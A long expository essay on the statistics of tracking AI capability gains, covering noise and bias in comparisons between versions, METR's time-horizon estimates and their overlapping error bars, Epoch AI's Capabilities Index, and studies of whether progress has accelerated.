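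Using the same questions for every comparison reduces the total error only slightly if both models are rerun each time. The question-sampling noise cancels, but every rerun adds new run-to-run noise. If run-to-run noise makes up four-fifths of the variance of each comparison, as Wang found on MATH500, the standard error after ten steps is still about 6.4 points. A developer can avoid most of this added noise by saving the old version's answers and reusing them, provided the test conditions haven't changed.

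A consistent bias is worse than noise because it grows in proportion to m. In the earlier example, comparing the best of ten runs of a new version with the average of ten runs of the old one inflated the gain by 2.3 points. After ten releases measured this way, the announced gains would add up to 23 points even if the model had never improved. A fixed-baseline comparison made the same way would be wrong by only 2.3 points.

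### Where the analogies fail

Non-inferiority tests guard against losses, but the capabilities of AI models usually rise. Comparison with a distant reference model therefore becomes worse at catching losses, as it did in the simulation by Feng and colleagues, though it still measures the total gain well. Rules meant to catch gains have the reverse of the biocreep problem if they compare each version only with the last, because small gains can add up undetected. If a developer has to act only when a new version is more than 2 points better than the last, ten versions could gain almost 20 points without triggering the rule. The choice of reference model therefore matters in AI rules.

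Control charts are also designed for processes that engineers can return to a normal state after an alarm, but model development has no normal state. A chart with a fixed target would keep raising alarms as long as models improved, and the useful information would be how fast they were improving.

Factories produce thousands of similar items, while each model version is a single product with its own training run. A series of ten versions is shorter than the average delays in the table above. Versions tested on the same questions also tend to share errors, and control charts are sensitive to such correlation. Bourazas shows that a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before.

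AI developers can rerun an old model without the risk of harm that drug researchers take when they give patients a placebo. As long as a developer keeps its old models in working order, it can test each new version directly against the first version, the previous one and any in between.

Tests also change, which is the closest parallel to the changing drug effects that caused most of the biocreep in the simulations. Developers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, and subtracting a score on the old test from one on the new test doesn't measure a gain. To continue the series, they have to run at least one model on both tests. The total gain is then the gain on the old test up to that model plus the gain on the new test after it. Even if a point means the same on both tests, each part has its own error, so after one replacement the standard error is √2 times as large as on a single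 test, and after three it is twice as large.

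## METR's time horizons and their overlapping error bars

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. Its chart shows rapid growth over several years, but the error bars of neighbouring models overlap. How closely the errors for different models are related determines whether the chart can show changes from one model to the next as well as the overall trend.

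*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not two hours of the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

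### From task results to a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in early 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by hiring skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, each task typically had about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

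Each AI model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance p of completing a task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the task's human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When a task's length t equals the model's time horizon h, the model's chance of success p is 50% whatever the slope β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. With a shallower slope of 0.6, its chance of completing the 15-minute task falls to 70%.

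METR chooses the h and β that make the model's passes and fails most probable. Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR sorts the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by 1/√(family size). A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. METR runs this procedure separately for each AI model.

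Finally, METR estimates the trend by plotting the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fitting a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that horizons double at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the calculation does not build in the exponential growth.

METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in each direction. Running the same tasks more often would help only a little, because a model usually gets the same result on a task each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared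 with about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw from the fitted curve.

### Five models and one trend

METR published these horizons for five models released in 2025:

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

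The figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The models are listed by horizon, not by release date.

Each model's interval overlaps the next one's, but METR estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days across models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. That is 2.8 doublings a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.4. This rate is nearly ten standard errors above zero, so random variation in tasks and attempts cannot plausibly explain the growth.

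As in the ten-step example, distant models are easier to separate than neighbours. The time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 5.3, and their intervals don't overlap.

### What overlapping intervals leave open

Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times as large as each estimate's, so the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors.

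METR's estimates also share errors because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that are easy for AI relative to how long they take people, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between two horizons will be less wrong than either horizon. METR's published intervals don't reflect this advantage of paired comparison because the bootstrap treats each model separately.

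The size of the advantage depends on the correlation r between the two models' errors. On a natural logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. Opus 4 therefore has a standard error of ln(170/58)/3.92 = 0.27, and GPT-5 has one of ln(480/117)/3.92 = 0.36. The gap between them is ln(214/101) = 0.75. Miller's formula for paired standard errors then gives:

- With r = 0, the standard error of the gap is 0.45 and z is 1.7, which is not significant.
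- With r = 0.8, the standard error is 0.22 and z is 3.5, which is clearly significant.

The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. For this pair, any correlation above about 0.3 makes the difference significant. The same calculation for other pairs gives these z values:

| Models compared | Ratio of horizons | z if r = 0 | z if r = 0.5 | z if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
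| Opus 4 and o3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 |

None of the four neighbouring pairs differs significantly at a correlation of 0 or 0.5, but two do at 0.8. The most distant pair differs significantly at all three correlations. These results are approximate because the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 extend further above the estimate than below it, even on a logarithmic scale.

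METR's task results and analysis code are public, so an analyst could replace the assumed correlations with a measured one by bootstrapping two models together. Each repetition would draw one set of families and tasks, fit both models' curves to it and record the ratio of the two horizons.

METR ran o3 on the same tasks with two different software systems and measured time horizons of 94 minutes (49 to 171) and 78 minutes (39 to 150). The intervals largely overlap, but METR found a significant difference between the systems when it used a paired test to compare o3's scores task by task.

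The correlation also determines how far apart two releases must be before the test can separate them reliably. For models with the standard errors of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, 80% power requires the following:

| Correlation between errors | True ratio of horizons needed | Time to grow that much at one doubling per 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 4 months |

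Developers often release models faster than that. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On trend, time horizons would grow by a factor of only 1.5 in that time.

### The dispute over recent steps

In April 2026, critics of the chart argued that it shows the trend over several years but fails to separate models with obvious differences in ability. They cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, whose interval overlaps substantially with that of GPT-4, released in March 2023. They also objected that the chart's upper edge cut off the interval for Opus 4.6, which hid how uncertain that estimate was.

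They traced the problem to a shortage of long tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 94% of attempts at tasks lasting from 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The total of 228 tasks therefore overstates how much evidence there is about a strong model.

A METR researcher accepted that the intervals were large and that there were too few long tasks. But the researcher replied that the differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite that the models share, and suggested that METR needs a better way to present the uncertainty.

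The reply is right that overlapping intervals don't show that a test has failed to separate two models. Without the correlations, it is harder to establish whether most differences are significant. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than those for single models. If the two kinds of error bar were equally wide, the correlation would be about 0.5. Slightly narrower error bars for comparisons would imply a slightly higher correlation, close to the 0.6 at which two of the four neighbouring pairs in the table become significant.

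Kwa also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Differences that small are hard to detect. If the standard error of each model's log time horizon is 0.3, detecting a 20% gain with 80% power would require the two models' errors to have a correlation of about 0.98.

Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend the most important result, not the horizon of any particular model. That slope changes little if GPT-2's horizon was three seconds rather than half a second. The longer horizon removes 2.6 of the roughly 15 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. This would lower the growth rate by about a sixth in a calculation using only those two models, and by less in a line fitted to many.

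This defence supports the claim that capabilities have grown exponentially, but it is little help in deciding whether the latest model has crossed a threshold. That decision depends on the newest estimates, which are the least certain.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Much shorter tasks give little information, and once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the suite is nearly saturated, with few or no tasks above the length being estimated. METR then has to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the data, which makes the upper end of the confidence interval very uncertain.

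According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper limit of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

Opus 4.6 soon used up most of the added measurement range. After the March correction, its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper limit is more than 12 times the lower. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably.

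The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than double the one for Opus 4.5. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, z is only between 2.0 and 2.5, depending on how much the correction lowered the older model's horizon. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference is not significant. The doubling is doubtful because the newer model was close to the test's limit, and a less saturated test would have detected it easily.

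Near that limit, small choices in the analysis also have large effects. In March, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had included by mistake. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models.

A few failures on very easy tasks can have the same effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so an occasional failure there makes the fitted slope shallower. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

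METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but the figure for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On one, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considered the high scores legitimate. With so few long tasks, an improvement in one kind of work can change the overall estimate.

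Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Of these, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it put Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours. All these figures lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR's error bars do cover the effect of choosing a different curve, but only because they are very wide.

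On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and said that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Comparing two of the strongest models could then show that both were beyond the suite's range, but not how far apart they were.

### How new tasks and software moved old scores

METR has changed its test as models improved, which makes it harder to compare results from different versions. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To keep the results comparable, METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Some of the others were no longer available.

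The AI models were the same, but their horizons changed:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

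The gaps between models changed when the task suite did, so the errors for different models don't move together perfectly. If they did, the new tasks would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's on the old suite, but only 3% longer on the new one. Opus 4.5, which follows GPT-5 in the table, went from 2.1 times GPT-5's horizon to 1.5 times. Someone comparing one model with the next would have drawn different conclusions from the two suites.

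METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, with a smaller contribution from the software. It checked the software separately by running five models on the old tasks with both systems:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

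GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria than with Inspect, probably because Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them better. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third with Inspect, but its scores did not change significantly. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks with both systems, each model's horizon differed by no more than three minutes between the two.

The critics had also wrongly complained that METR didn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that many programmers use. METR had compared both with its own scaffolds and found no significant difference. Such checks matter for version comparisons because a new model tested with a better scaffold could appear to have improved more than it did.

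Changing the suite also changed the estimated trend. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so the estimated growth rate rose by about a quarter. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The trend since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that calculation kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns against treating this as agreement, because the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. According to METR, the estimate probably changed because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Time horizons still doubled steadily under the new suite, but the measured doubling time depended partly on which tasks METR chose.

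### Uncertainty in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, although people differ greatly in how long they take. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, so task lengths are least reliable for the tasks that matter most for new models.

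Random errors in METR's estimates of task length can bias the newest models' horizons upwards. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include some whose lengths METR has overestimated, and a model that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate the bias, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower, with a large margin of error. The bias barely affected models before Opus 4.5.

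A bias that inflates only the newest models' time horizons also makes the trend too steep, but the effect is limited. Time horizons doubled about 7.7 times between the March version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Cutting the Opus 4.6 figure by 36%, METR's adjustment for the standard curve, would remove 0.6 of those doublings, or about 8%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method, which included the uncertainty in human completion times when estimating the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons' intervals widened by 14%.

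The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Like the shared errors in the ten-step example, such an error would leave the slope almost unchanged.

An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter, and growth slower, than they really are. Kwa describes a related concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that the apparent acceleration during 2025 could be wrong if METR's estimates for the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low. Kwa considers the long-run doubling time more reliable because the longest tasks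 are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

The horizontal distances on the fitted curves depend on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian questioned this assumption in an October 2026 reanalysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve built from several joined pieces. All the AI models shared the same spline.

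The spline was almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for an AI model than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

The flat region also makes horizons there hard to measure. If success hardly changes with task length, a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. This may partly explain why the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all under ten minutes, moved so much when METR changed its tasks or software.

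To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curves to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their estimates beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. A bootstrap measures how much the answer varies with the tasks and attempts, but it can't detect that the curve has the wrong shape because it fits the same type of curve every time.

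In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. They also plotted each model's general ability, which they estimated from its results on all the tasks without converting the estimate into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to general ability on the task suite than to the literal length of task a model can handle.

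Their method can also check new task suites. Longer tasks could produce another flat region, where a small improvement would raise horizons sharply, or a steep one, where a large improvement would raise them only slightly.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) sums up the difficulty of tracking fast progress with a fixed test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and some that take people far longer than those in the original suite.

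Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons continue to double, now roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Both news reports give the original chart's doubling time as about four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven months. Four months matches the later 131-day estimate.

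The new doubling time falls inside the earlier interval of 107 to 161 days, so it is weak evidence of a further acceleration. The change in tasks also weakens the comparison, since the previous change of task suite shortened the doubling time by 34 days without any change in the models. Estimates of recent acceleration from other evidence are also imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR puts Anthropic's recent progress at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

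The growth in horizons comes from tasks whose results a program can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. The update also included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation-design task has the opposite problem from saturation. If every model's designs get the lowest mark, the task can't separate two versions even if the newer one came much closer to a useful design. METR could detect such gains with a finer scale, for example by having several researchers rate each design in detail. But those ratings would add noise, and Card and colleagues found that small studies using human ratings of language systems usually miss all but large differences.

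## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a common scale across benchmarks

METR writes harder tasks when the old ones become too easy for new models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, instead combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI covers many more models than METR's chart, but successive releases are also hard to tell apart on it.

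### Why a long series has no single test

Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark hard enough for current models is too hard to be useful for much older ones. GPT-2 would have scored 0% on FrontierMath, and o3 would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Neither benchmark could measure the progress between those two models.

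Few models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but includes 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth.

### One equation for models and benchmarks

To put all the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues gave each one an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

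score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability.

This is an item response model, a tool from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Such models normally use the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores because question-level results are often unavailable. Their method adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points.

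The slope determines which models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The equation gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
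| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 163 | 80% | 98% |

When a model's ECI is near a benchmark's difficulty, a gain of 3 ECI points adds about 16 percentage points to its score on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML. From an ECI of 160 to 163, the gain is only 2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 4 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply near the benchmark's difficulty, which makes it better at separating neighbouring models there, but it saturates sooner.

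### Linking two models through a third

The equation can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A took only an old benchmark, model C took only a new one, and model B took both:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | – | 40% |

Rearranging the equation gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α. If both slopes are 0.1, model B is ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 = 13.9 points above the old benchmark's difficulty. Model A is at that difficulty, so model B is 13.9 points ahead of model A. Model B is 13.9 points below the new benchmark's difficulty and model C is 4.1 points below it, so model C is 9.8 points ahead of model B. Model C is therefore 13.9 + 9.8 = 23.7 points ahead of model A.

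These four scores can't also determine the slopes. To estimate one benchmark's slope relative to another's, an analyst needs scores on both benchmarks from at least two models of different ability.

Any error in B's scores affects the link. If B scores 17% on the new benchmark instead of 20%, C's estimated lead over A rises by 2.0 points, and so does the lead of every other new model connected to A only through B. Comparisons among the new models don't change. The same error of 3 percentage points has a larger effect when B's score is close to zero. Scoring 2% instead of 5% would move the link by 9.5 points.

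With ten linking models and independent errors, the link's error would be about a third as large as with one. The benefit is smaller if the linking models share a weakness, for example because one developer trained them all for the same kind of work. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing and similar effects.

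Ho and colleagues found that loosening a similar requirement produced more models with implausibly high or low abilities. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models yet score well on them. Links to models from before 2023 are also weak. The estimated gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues warn that sparse data make the older estimates unreliable.

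### Anchors and intervals

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

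The two anchor models have fixed scores, so their intervals have no width. Other models' intervals describe their position relative to the anchors. Any error in the measured distance between the anchors stretches or shrinks the whole scale, which moves the scores of all models above GPT-5 in the same direction. The errors in those scores are probably correlated, as they are for METR's time horizons.

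Until recently, Epoch AI computed the intervals by refitting the index to 500 bootstrap samples and taking the middle 90% of each model's scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a replacement that gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between models.

The Bayesian method produces thousands of sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, with more plausible values appearing more often. A model's ECI is its average ability across the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Since every set includes all the models, an analyst can count the sets in which one model ranks above another, which accounts for the correlation between the errors in their estimated abilities.

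### How far apart flagship models must be

Epoch AI published these scores from data accessed on September 1, 2026, with intervals from the older bootstrap method. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, which makes it possible to calculate z for each step under an assumed correlation r:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on previous version listed | z if r = 0 | z if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
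| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
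| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Three of the eight steps are significant if the errors are independent, and four if their correlation is 0.5. Over the whole table, Claude Opus gained 11.6 points and GPT gained 11.4, both more than five standard errors even if the errors are independent.

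The strongest models in the table have standard errors of about 1.75 points. Detecting a difference between two such models with 80% power requires a true gap of 6.9 points if r is 0, 4.9 if r is 0.5, and 3.1 if r is 0.8. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score rises by these amounts in about six, four and three months, respectively.

The record advanced in even smaller steps, rising from 136.6 to 162.5 between September 2024 and June 2026 through twelve increases with a median of 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, only the first increase, from o1-mini to o1, would be significant.

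Scores have since risen to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the standard errors are still about 1.75 points, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is not significant unless the correlation between the errors in the two scores is above about 0.8. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra later took the top two places, but that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on a set of real work tasks.

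Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. Epoch AI once gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval of 151.5–158.4. In the September data, its score was 153.1 and its interval had narrowed to 151.3–155.1. A developer who compares a new model's score with an old model's original score may therefore be mixing two versions of the index, so both scores should come from the same fit.

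### How the choice of benchmarks changes the result

A single ability score hides differences between kinds of work. Astra's lead comes partly from mathematics, where it has a record score of 170 on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index. On the software engineering index, it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. An overall index with more programming benchmarks could reverse their order.

Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Splitting a benchmark into two halves also roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same.

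The long-run trend is less sensitive to these choices. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they repeated the fit 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, the median estimate was 0.54 and the middle 95% ran from 0.43 to 0.64.

They also checked whether developers inflate the index by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not significant. A modest effect is still possible, and randomly dropping benchmarks can't reveal a bias that most of them share.

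### Epoch's study of acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time:

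| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Different levels and rates for reasoning models and others |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with or without a break | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by p |
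| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at date t₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested the curves on later data. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. They then added the later models to the fitted data one at a time, predicting the remaining scores again after each addition. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

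To check whether the winning curve depended on a few models, Epoch AI repeated the comparison without each model in turn. For versions of the data with one value per day, it removed each continuous block covering 10% of the series. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer models, beating it in one trial is enough. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

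The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the reasoning split gave the best forecasts. In it, reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the study could not determine an exact growth rate.

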